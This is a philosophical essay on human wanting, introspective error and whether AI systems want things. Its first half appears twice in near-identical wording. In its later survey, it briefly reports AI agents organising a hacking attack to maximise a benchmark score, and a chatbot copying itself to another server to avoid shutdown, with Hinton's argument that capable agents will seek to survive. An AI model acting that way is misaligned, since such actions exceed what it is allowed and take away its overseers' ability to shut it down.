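# What Errors of Self-Knowledge Show about Human Wanting and AI Motivation

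## Human wanting and the argument that it is special

Wanting is the state that moves a person or an animal to bring something about, such as getting a drink or moving house. Philosophers disagree about what sort of state it is. One answer, based on neuroscience and the branch of AI that trains machines by reward, is that to want something is to have learned to expect reward from it. Many people find this hard to believe of themselves. They also think that an AI system such as a chatbot has only learned predictions inside it, and so does not want anything in the sense that they do. Their confidence comes partly from how wanting seems from the inside. Psychologists have been testing this kind of introspective evidence for about fifty years, with mixed results.

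Suppose Ruth has looked at six flats and wants the top-floor one by the canal. When a friend asks why, she says it is the light in the kitchen. She might know three things at this point. The first is what she wants, which is this flat and not the other five. The second is why she wants it. The cause might be the light, the gloomy basement the agent showed her just before, or a likeness to her grandmother's house that she has not noticed. The third is what kind of state her wanting is. It might be a readiness to act, a feeling, a judgement that the flat is good, or a forecast that her brain has made from her past experience of flats and mornings in them.

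Ruth can be right about what she wants and wrong about why she wants it or what kind of state she is in. Similarly, people with a headache know that their head hurts, but they often blame the wrong thing for it and can't tell from the pain what their nerves are doing. When Ruth says "I want it for the light," she reports what she wants and offers a cause that may or may not be the real one, but she leaves open what kind of state she is in. These questions are easier to confuse with wanting than with a headache, because one short sentence seems to answer them all.

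Philosophers have mostly asked what kind of thing a desire is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) groups their answers by the feature each treats as central. On the most widely held theory, Ruth wants the flat if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get it for her. This theory may count too much as desire. Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may find himself serving that way, even though he does not want to double-fault. Galen Strawson treats pleasure as central. He thinks that desire requires consciousness, and that a creature that could never act would still have desires if some things would please it. Others hold that to want the flat is to have it appear good to you. Rats are a problem for this view, because they want to get away from cats but probably do not represent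 anything as good. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with a learning mechanism. On his view, to want the flat is to use the representation of having it to drive reward-based learning, and action and pleasure are only usual effects of the desire.

None of the theories in this list is generally accepted, so anyone who says that human wanting differs in kind from whatever goes on in a machine is taking a side in an open dispute, often without noticing.

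### Wanting, liking and reward

"Wanting" is used broadly here, for any state that moves an agent to bring something about, whether or not the agent feels it. Liking is the pleasure an agent takes in a thing when it has it. The two usually occur together, so it took experiments to separate them. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain regions that matter for reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord. Yet when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as healthy rats, so they still liked sugar even though they did not want it. In addiction the reverse can happen, and a drug user can want the drug more and more while liking it no better than before.

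Robinson and Berridge also report a case that shows why the definition leaves feeling out. Cocaine users in a study by Fischman could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak for them to feel, and they said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling the two equally. They pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge count this as wanting without any conscious desire for the thing chosen. A sceptic could answer that it is mere conditioning and does not deserve the word, but then the sceptic is using "wanting" for something that has to be felt, and that is one of the points in dispute. (When Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks they mean something narrower, a pull that dopamine mediates and that cues often set off. Ruth's considered wish to live by the canal may involve a good deal besides.)

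Reward, in the technical sense, is a signal that a learning system treats as good and that changes what the system does later. A learned reward prediction, also called a learned value, is an estimate from experience of how much reward a situation or action will lead to. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) gives the standard laboratory example. A red light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. After enough repetitions, the mouse's dopamine system responds to the light, and its response to the pellet fades because the pellet is now expected. The pellet is the reward, and the mouse has acquired a learned reward prediction for the light.

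Introspection is learning about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way that others cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that people can also learn about their own minds from the outside, by watching their own behaviour or reading psychology. If Ruth notices that she keeps reopening the listing for the canal flat and infers that she wants it, she has not introspected, because her friend could have inferred it from the same evidence.

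Confabulation is giving a sincere but ill-grounded explanation of one's own choice or state without knowing that it is ill-grounded. It is not lying, since the speaker believes the explanation, and the explanation can be true. Ruth may say "the light" only because people often mention light when they talk about kitchens, and the light may happen to be what moved her.

### How a language model is made

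A language model starts as a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. Engineers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the text runs "the kitchen gets the morning" and the next word is "sun". The network's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "sun", which is about 0.5 if it gave 60 per cent and about 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent. A procedure then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The trained network can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, an insult or a proof. To write at length, the program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to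 the text, and repeats.

Once a model can continue text well, developers train it further to make it a helpful assistant. In one common method, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer (a gap of 0 means 50 per cent, a gap of 1 about 73, a gap of 3 about 95), and training adjusts the scores until those chances fit people's choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The reward can also come from something other than human preferences, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. When training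 ends, developers normally stop changing the model's weights, and the finished model answers users without receiving any reward.

### The argument in five steps

The exceptionalist claim is that human wanting differs in kind from learned reward prediction and from anything in present AI systems. One argument for it starts from inner experience:

1. From the inside, wanting does not seem to be a learned prediction of reward.
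2. Introspection shows what kind of process wanting is.
3. So human wanting is not learned reward prediction.
4. What drives an AI system is only learned prediction.
5. So AI systems do not want in the human sense.

This argument is a reconstruction. Writers on the subject tend to assert one or two of its steps and leave the reader to fill in the others, which is one reason for numbering the steps.

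Step 1 is hard to deny as a description of how wanting seems to people. The encyclopedia's entry on desire says that learning-based theories, mainly Schroeder's, have "the least a priori credibility" of those it covers. Nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning, and the theory allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to desire sunny days. Schroeder's theory is not quite the one that step 1 denies, because he holds that desire determines what counts as a reward, whereas a learned reward prediction estimates how much reward is coming. But both sound equally foreign to a person looking at a flat. A reader of Herd's essay put the intuition more sharply, writing that heroin would excite his reward system enormously, yet it would be wrong to say that he prefers heroin. Herd replied that his own refusal to seek out heroin reflects everything he predicts would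 follow, including a life of stealing for the next fix. That is a fair reply, but in making it Herd concedes that the simple version, in which people want whatever promises the biggest immediate thrill, fits neither behaviour nor experience.

Step 1 is ambiguous, however. Saying that wanting does not seem to be reward prediction can mean that Ruth looks inward and finds no sign of a prediction, or that she finds something that rules a prediction out. Her wanting also shows no sign of being an event among brain cells, yet few people conclude that brain cells have nothing to do with it. The argument needs the stronger reading, and step 2 has to supply it.

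Few writers state step 2 outright. Among recent writers, Jessica Hullman comes closest, in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (2026), which disputes the suggestion that faults in AI self-reports should be excused because human ones are faulty too. She argues that people have words like "desire" and "intention" partly because they perceive in themselves a difference between more and less genuine versions of these states, and so "the referent for these terms is grounded in subjective experience". She allows that people may be unable to report faithfully what exactly they desired, and she doesn't object to looking for analogous processes in machines. Her claim is about where the word gets its meaning, and that falls short of step 2. People picked out heat by how it feels long before anyone knew what heat was, and they could not learn what it was from the feeling. To get from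 Hullman's view to step 3, one has to add that inner experience reveals the nature of the thing it picks out.

Strawson's theory comes closer to supplying that. If desiring is just being disposed to feel pleased or displeased, then feelings are part of what desire is, and a person's own experience has some authority on what kind of thing desire is. But some mechanism must underlie the disposition. Ruth's brain could produce her pleasure at the thought of the flat through learned reward predictions, and she couldn't tell this from the pleasure itself.

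Cognitive scientists would mostly reject step 2. In the encyclopedia entry *Introspection*, Sackur (2026) writes that when people's accounts of their mental processes conflict with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence, the consensus always favours the model. That consensus doesn't prove cognitive scientists right, but there is a reason for it. In the late nineteenth century, psychologists made introspection their main method and set guidelines for doing it rigorously. They then disagreed about whether thoughts can occur without sensory imagery, and since both sides had only introspective evidence, the debate became what Sackur calls a standoff of "my introspection against yours". Trained observers could not settle what kind of thing a thought is by introspection, yet step 2 relies on untrained observers to settle the same sort of question about wanting.

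Some writers openly dispute step 3. Herd suggests that the word "values", when applied to humans, "might mean almost exactly what it does in RL" (reinforcement learning), where it means an estimate of future reward. He extends this from the mouse's red light to abstractions such as freedom, and acknowledges that he is extrapolating from animal experiments with short, simple predictions.

People assert step 4 more freely than the other steps. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division and is familiar with the technology, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems are "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* makes fun of interviewing models about their preferences. It suggests that if the software was built to predict the next token and then tuned to sound like a helpful assistant, interviewing it is like a pastry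 chef asking his croissant whether it is flaky. David Leslie, quoted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), says that such systems "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how often the strings occur together. Leslie drew a conclusion about meaning and understanding, but people use the same premise to draw one about wanting.

The account of training given above raises two problems for step 4. One is the word "only". The task engineers trained a network to do is different from what the network does internally to perform it, and *Understanding Large Language Models* endorses the reply that complicated instrumental objectives can grow out of simpler ones. For example, a network trained to predict the next move in records of chess games would predict better if it worked out what each player was trying to achieve. This does not show that any language model has wants,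 but it does show that the question remains open even if the model was trained to predict.

The other problem is the word "prediction". Step 3 is the claim that human wanting is not learned *reward* prediction. Step 4 is the claim that AI systems run on learned prediction, but in the first stage of training the model learns to predict text. The reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and it is a separate network that the assistant's users never interact with. The language model learns to produce what scores well, which it might do with or without an internal estimate of the score. So steps 3 and 4 do not fit together. To connect them, an exceptionalist has to claim that human wanting is not learned prediction of any sort, whether of text, reward or anything else, which goes well beyond step 1. An exceptionalist can make this wider claim, and I suspect most people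 who find the argument attractive have it in mind.

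## Human wanting and the argument that it is special

Wanting is the state that moves a person or an animal to bring something about, such as getting a drink, seeing an old friend or moving house. Philosophers disagree about what sort of state it is. One view, which draws on neuroscience and the branch of AI that trains machines by reward, is that to want something is to have learned to expect reward from it. Many people find this hard to believe of themselves. They also think that an AI system such as a chatbot contains only learned predictions, and so doesn't want anything in the sense that they do. Part of their confidence comes from how their own wanting seems to them. Psychologists have been testing this kind of introspective evidence for about fifty years, with mixed results.

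Suppose Ruth has looked at six flats and wants the top-floor one by the canal. When a friend asks why, she says it is the light in the kitchen. She might know three things about her wanting. The first is which flat she wants. The second is why she wants it. The cause could be the light, the gloomy basement that the agent showed her just before, or a likeness to her grandmother's house that she has not noticed. The third is what kind of state her wanting is. It could be a readiness to act, a feeling, a judgement that the flat is good, or a forecast that her brain has built from earlier flats and mornings.

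Ruth can be right about what she wants but wrong about why she wants it or what kind of state she is in. Similarly, people with a headache know that their head hurts, but they often blame the wrong thing for it, and they can't tell from the pain what their nerves are doing. It is easier to confuse these questions when the state is wanting, because one short sentence ("I want it for the light") seems to answer them all. When Ruth says this, she states what she wants and offers a cause that may or may not be the real one, but she leaves open what kind of state she is in.

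The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts theories of desire by the feature that each puts first. On the most widely held theory, Ruth wants the flat if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get it for her. That may be too broad. Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may find himself serving that way, even though he does not want to double-fault. Galen Strawson puts pleasure first. He thinks that desire requires consciousness, and that a creature that could never act would still have desires if some things would please it. Others hold that to want the flat is for it to appear good. Rats are a puzzle for this theory, because they want to get away from cats but probably do not represent anything as good. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with a learning mechanism. On his view,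 to want the flat is to use the representation of having it to drive reward-based learning, and action and pleasure are only the usual effects of desire.

No theory in this list is generally accepted, so anyone who says that human wanting differs in kind from whatever goes on in a machine is taking a side in an open dispute, often without noticing.

### Wanting, liking and reward

The broad sense of "wanting" covers any state that moves an agent to bring something about, whether or not the agent feels it. Liking is the pleasure an agent takes in something it has. The two usually occur together, so it took experiments to separate them. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain regions that matter for reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued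 anything of their own accord. Yet when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment, so they still liked sugar even though they did not want it. In addiction the reverse can happen, and a drug user can want the drug more and more while liking it no better than before.

Robinson and Berridge also report a case that shows why the definition leaves feeling out. Cocaine users in a study by Fischman could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak for them to feel, and they said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling the two equally. They pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge count this as wanting without any conscious desire for the target. A sceptic could answer that it is mere conditioning and does not deserve the word, but then the sceptic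 is keeping "wanting" for something that people feel, and that is one of the points in dispute. (When Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks they mean something narrower, a pull that depends on dopamine and that cues often set off. Ruth's considered wish to live by the canal may involve a good deal besides.)

Reward, in the technical sense, is a signal that a learning system treats as good and that changes what the system does later. A learned reward prediction, also called a learned value, is an estimate from experience of how much reward a situation or action will lead to. Herd, in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), gives the standard laboratory example. A red light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. After enough repetitions, the mouse's dopamine system responds to the light, and its response to the pellet fades because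 the mouse now expects it. The food is the reward, and the mouse has formed a learned reward prediction about the light.

Introspection is learning about one's own current or very recent mental states by a route that others do not have. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes, people can also learn about their own minds by looking at their past behaviour or reading psychology. If Ruth notices that she keeps reopening the listing and infers that she wants the canal flat, she has not introspected, because her friend could have used the same evidence.

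Confabulation is giving a sincere but ill-grounded explanation of one's own choice or state without knowing that it is ill-grounded. It differs from lying because the speaker believes the explanation, which may even be true. Ruth may say "the light" only because people tend to mention light when they talk about kitchens, but she may be right by luck that the light moved her.

### How a language model is made

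A language model starts as a neural network, which is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, initially set more or less at random. Engineers feed it text split into words and pieces of words (tokens), and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text so far is "the kitchen gets the morning" and the next word is "sun", the network's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "sun": about 0.5 if it gave 60 per cent, about 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent. A procedure then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the engineers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. The trained network can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, an insult or a proof. To write at length, the program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats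 the process.

A model that continues text well is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers train it further. In one common method, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers. The usual formula converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer (a gap of 0 means 50 per cent, a gap of 1 about 73, a gap of 3 about 95), and training adjusts the scores until those chances fit people's actual choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The reward can also depend on something other than human preference, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct.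 When training ends, the developers normally stop changing the model's weights, and the finished model answers users without receiving any reward.

### The argument in five steps

The exceptionalist claim is that human wanting differs in kind from learned reward prediction and from anything in present AI systems. One argument for it starts from inner experience:

1. From the inside, wanting does not seem to be a learned prediction of reward.
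2. Introspection shows what kind of process wanting is.
3. So human wanting is not learned reward prediction.
4. What drives an AI system is only learned prediction.
5. So AI systems do not want in the human sense.

This is a reconstruction of the argument. Writers on the subject tend to assert one or two steps and leave the rest to the reader, which is one reason the steps are numbered here.

Step 1 is hard to deny as a report of how things strike people. According to the encyclopedia's entry on desire, learning-based theories such as Schroeder's have "the least a priori credibility" of all the theories. Nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning, and the theory allows a creature to desire sunny days even if it can neither move nor feel. (Schroeder's theory differs somewhat from the one rejected in step 1. For him desire settles what counts as a reward, whereas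 a learned reward prediction is an estimate of how much reward is coming. Both sound equally foreign to a person looking at a flat.) A reader of Herd's essay put the intuition more sharply. Heroin would excite his reward system, he wrote, but it would be wrong to say he prefers it. Herd replied that his own refusal to go looking for heroin reflects the whole forecast, including a life of stealing for the next fix. The reply is fair, but in making it Herd concedes that the simple version, in which people want whatever promises the biggest immediate thrill, fits neither behaviour nor experience.

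Step 1 can still mislead, because it has two readings. The claim that wanting does not seem to be reward prediction can mean that Ruth looks inward and finds no sign of a prediction, or that she finds something that rules one out. The argument needs the second, stronger reading, and step 2 has to supply it. Finding no sign of a prediction is not enough, since Ruth's wanting also shows no sign of being an event among brain cells, and few people conclude from this that brain cells have nothing to do with it.

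Step 2 is rarely stated explicitly. The closest recent version is in Jessica Hullman's *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (2026), which argues against excusing faulty AI self-reports on the grounds that human ones are faulty too. Hullman argues that people have words like "desire" and "intention" partly because they perceive in themselves a difference between more and less genuine versions of these states, and so "the referent for these terms is grounded in subjective experience". She accepts that people may be unable to report accurately what exactly they desired, and she does not object to looking for analogous processes in machines. Her claim is about where the words get their meaning, which is weaker than step 2. People identified heat by how it feels long before anyone knew what heat was, and the feeling did not reveal its nature. Hullman's view leads to step 3 only with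 the added premise that inner experience reveals the nature of what it identifies.

Strawson's theory comes closer to supplying that. If desiring just is being disposed to feel pleased or displeased, then how things feel is more than a symptom of desire, and a person's own experience has some authority over the question of kind. But some mechanism must underlie the disposition. Ruth's brain could produce her pleasure at the thought of the flat through learned reward predictions, and she could not learn this from the pleasure itself.

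Step 2 also goes against the practice of cognitive science. Sackur (2026) writes in *Introspection* that when people's accounts of their own mental processes conflict with the best model supported by neural and behavioural evidence, the consensus would always favour the model. This consensus does not prove the profession right, but the profession had a reason for it. In the late nineteenth century, psychologists made introspection their main method and had guidelines for doing it rigorously. They then disagreed about what thoughts are made of, and in particular whether some have no sensory component. Both camps relied on introspective evidence alone, so the debate became what Sackur calls a standoff of "my introspection against yours". Step 2 asks Ruth to settle the same sort of question about wanting by introspection, without any guidelines.

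Some writers openly dispute step 3. Herd, for example, suggests that the word "values", applied to humans, "might mean almost exactly what it does in RL" (reinforcement learning), where it means an estimate of future reward. He extends this idea from the mouse's red light to abstractions such as freedom, but acknowledges that most of the good evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions.

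Writers assert Step 4 more freely than any other step. Suleyman (2026), who heads Microsoft AI and so knows the technology, calls AI systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow" in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* pokes fun at interviewing models about their preferences. It suggests that, if engineers designed the software to predict the next token and then tuned it to play a helpful assistant, this might be like a pastry chef asking his croissant whether it is flaky. David Leslie, quoted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), says that such systems "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how probably the strings occur together. He was drawing a conclusion about meaning, but the same premise can be used to draw one about wanting.

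The way engineers train these systems raises two problems for step 4, one of which concerns the word "only". What a network learned to do is different from what it does internally to accomplish it, and *Understanding Large Language Models* endorses the reply that complicated instrumental objectives can emerge from simpler ones. For example, a network trained to predict the next move in records of chess games would predict better if it worked out what each player was trying to achieve. Training on prediction therefore leaves open whether any language model has wants.

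The other problem is the word "prediction". Step 3 is the claim that human wanting is not learned *reward* prediction, and step 4 is the claim that AI systems run on learned prediction. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. A separate network that users never talk to, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model learns to produce answers that score well, which it might do with or without an internal estimate of the score. So steps 3 and 4 do not fit together. To connect them, an exceptionalist has to claim that human wanting is not learned prediction of any sort, whether of text or reward, which goes well beyond step 1. Most people who find the argument attractive probably have this broader claim in mind anyway.

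### Who rests on inner experience

Many people accept step 5, and most of them did not reach it through introspection. The science writer John Horgan (2026), in *Does AI Get Horny?*, relies on introspection only in part. He writes that AI lovers do not desire you "because they don’t desire. Period." He appeals to his own "first-hand knowledge" of lust, which he extends to other people by common sense. But he argues mainly from bodies and natural selection, and his case would be little weaker without the first-hand knowledge.

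Suleyman says that AI systems lack "innate preferences or underlying motivations" because, unlike organisms, language models do not have to keep themselves stable and alive. This is a biological argument and does not appeal to inner experience. In the same essay, he recounts how roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise a benchmark score, organised a hacking attack through a message board they had built for themselves. Since he describes these systems pursuing a goal, he must mean only that they lack motives of their own. They still seem to be candidates for wanting on the broad definition.

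Philosophers have drawn that line more carefully. Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but holds that these are "externally-imposed purposes (currently)", whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks that AI systems could come to have their own too. Tom Cochrane, in *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), allows that agents invent complex sub-goals but calls them "literally meaningless" apart from the aims that humans set, much as running past a defender means nothing apart from trying to score. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds no evidence that present systems have desires of their own. It takes its explanation from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who ties caring to having a body that must maintain itself. Even proof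 that introspection is worthless would not weaken any of these arguments.

Their opponents can also argue without relying on introspection. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot which had copied itself to another server "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine objects that the researchers in such a test had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all cost. Hinton reasons that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form sub-goals will see that it must survive to reach the goals people gave it. Whether or not he is right, his argument is about what goals require and does not depend on how wanting feels.

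*What Do LLMs Want?* quotes a research paper that answers the title question with "Nothing – at least not in the way humans do", but adds that the models behave as if they wanted things, in stable patterns shaped by training. *What Do LLMs Want?* objects to "nothing" because models do get a reward. Reward during training explains how a model came to behave as it does, but it does not settle whether the model now wants anything, or whether it wants in the way humans do.

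### Undercutting a claim and refuting it

Suppose a surveyor presses a damp meter to Ruth's kitchen wall and it reads "dry". He then discovers that the needle is stuck at "dry". This undercuts the claim that the wall is dry, because he has lost his reason for believing it, but it gives him no reason to think the wall is wet. He should go back to whatever he would have believed about a wall of that age without the reading. If he instead finds water running down the plaster, that refutes the claim, whether or not the meter works.

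Evidence that introspection is unreliable, like the stuck needle, removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If introspection cannot reveal what kind of process wanting is, step 2 fails and step 3 loses the support that steps 1 and 2 gave it, but human wanting might still be something other than learned reward prediction. Refuting step 3 would require evidence about wanting itself, for instance that the brain's reward-learning system accounts for what people pursue, including abstractions. Even refuting step 3 would not show that AI systems want things. Ruth's wanting could be entirely learned reward prediction while a language model, which learned to continue text and gets no reward in use, had nothing of the kind.

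Discovering that introspection is unreliable weakens an argument only to the extent that the argument relies on introspection. The arguments of Suleyman, Shea and Cochrane do not rely on it at all. The discovery does much more to weaken the case of someone who believes the exceptionalist claim mainly because wanting does not feel like a forecast.

It also depends on where self-knowledge fails. Ruth may know very well which flat she wants and still be wrong about what made her want it. An experiment that shows she is wrong about the kitchen light tests only her answer to the question of why. Step 2 relies on her answer to the question of kind, so we need a further argument to show that errors about why make that answer unreliable too.

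## Invented reasons for one's own choices

Ruth's remark about the light in the kitchen may have been a confabulation, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. Some say a confabulation has to be false, so Ruth was not confabulating if the light really had motivated her. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, requires only that the explanation be ill-grounded, because people who lack the relevant evidence sometimes give a true explanation by accident.

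It is not obvious what would count as proper grounds for a statement about one's own motives. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) offers a useful test for memory, based on where the memory came from rather than on whether it is false or ill-grounded. A genuine memory depends on what the person took in at the time, so if they had taken in something different, they would now seem to remember something different. A confabulated memory lacks this dependence even when it happens to be accurate. We can use the same test on reasons. Suppose the light did move Ruth, but she would still have said "the light" if the gloomy basement had moved her instead. Then her answer does not depend on the real cause, and she is right only by luck.

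Ruth would be lying if she told her friend she wanted the flat for its light when she knew she wanted it because an old boyfriend lived next door. She would be guessing if she said "probably the light" and knew it was a guess. If she wanted the flat for its morning sun because the agent had wrongly told her that the kitchen faced east, she would be making an ordinary mistake about the kitchen, but she would be right about why she wanted the flat.

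Doctors first observed confabulation in patients with memory disorders. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated dream-like confabulations from those that fill a gap in memory, and Kopelman later distinguished those prompted by a question from spontaneous ones. Bortolotti describes Henry, who has damage to the front of his brain. He says correctly that he is married and has four children, but he thinks he married four months ago rather than thirty years ago. When asked how he can already have four children, he says, falsely, that they are adopted. Patients like this have a strong feeling of being right, resist correction and act on what they say, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

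### The chicken and the shovel

Henry confabulated about his past, but the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a patient who confabulated about something his own hand had just done. Surgeons had treated the patient's epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In a split-brain patient like this, a picture on the right of the visual field goes to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. A picture on the left goes to the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand.

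The experimenter showed the patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. The patient then looked at a set of cards, which both hemispheres could see, and pointed to the ones that matched. His right hand chose a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, to go with the snow. According to Gazzaniga's summary for The Planetary Society, when the experimenter asked why, the patient said that the chicken matched the claw and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His explanation of the chicken was correct, but he made up the one for the shovel, because his left hemisphere did the talking and had no information about the snow.

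Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a process that keeps producing explanations of what the person does. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) describes a simpler case. An experimenter flashed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient stood up. When asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." In both cases the experimenter knew the real cause because he had supplied it. In ordinary life, we can rarely know the real cause of what someone does in this way.

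Neuroscientists have since revised parts of the standard account of split-brain patients. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that patients can tell whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and can do so with either hand or in words. Textbooks often say instead that patients report seeing nothing on the left while the left hand shows that they saw it. Patients who said "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify what they saw. Most patients cannot compare shapes or objects across the midline, but a few can, and surgeons did not cut the same connections in all of them. Patients' responses also seem much less divided than their perception. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, whether he answered with his left hand, right hand or voice. Nobody has settled whether a split brain contains one mind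 or two.

So the two hemispheres may not be separate minds, with one inventing reasons for what the other does. The chicken-shed answer is still a confabulation as long as the patient could not draw on the snow scene when he explained the shovel, which could be true even if he vaguely saw something on the left.

### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Ruth has an intact brain, so the evidence that bears on her has to come from healthy people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the most famous example. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, the two psychologists asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. They had been trying to sway people by changing how the stockings smelled, which did not work, but they found by accident that position affected the choice. People preferred the rightmost pair to the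 leftmost by almost four to one.

Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the full percentages from a later report by the same psychologists: 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right. With 52 people, that is 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, though the sample is small. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, and many looked worried that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad. In a larger study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

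Nisbett and Wilson found the same kind of error with words. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and then asked them questions such as to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide"), from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but almost none gave a pair as the reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the cue had probably affected.

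An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is harder to explain away. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hard solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

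People also believe they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother lets her baby drown in the bath. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

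These results do not show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that their own predictions about what would sway people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also point out that a participant who names the wrong cause may be naming one that also had an effect, and a larger one. For example, a student who says she chose Tide because she likes it is not obviously wrong, since the word pair may only have tipped the balance. They add that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that students might have credited the crib because the experimenter's question suggested that it mattered. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, develop this last kind of objection and conclude that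 it invalidates the data.

### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people can explain their choices fluently without looking inward, because they draw on shared beliefs about what usually causes what. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Some of these beliefs are explicit rules, such as that drivers stop when the light is changing. Others come from what a person has noticed in the past, or from a resemblance between cause and effect. The beliefs are often true, so explanations based on them are often correct. They can go wrong when the real cause doesn't seem like a sensible reason, as when someone likes a pair of stockings because it is at the right-hand end of a table but cites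 the knit.

This theory makes a testable prediction. Johansson and colleagues (2006) explain in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that if people have private information about their reasons, they should explain their own behaviour more accurately than outsiders who have only a general description of the situation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling post and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how much such facts would affect their own ratings.

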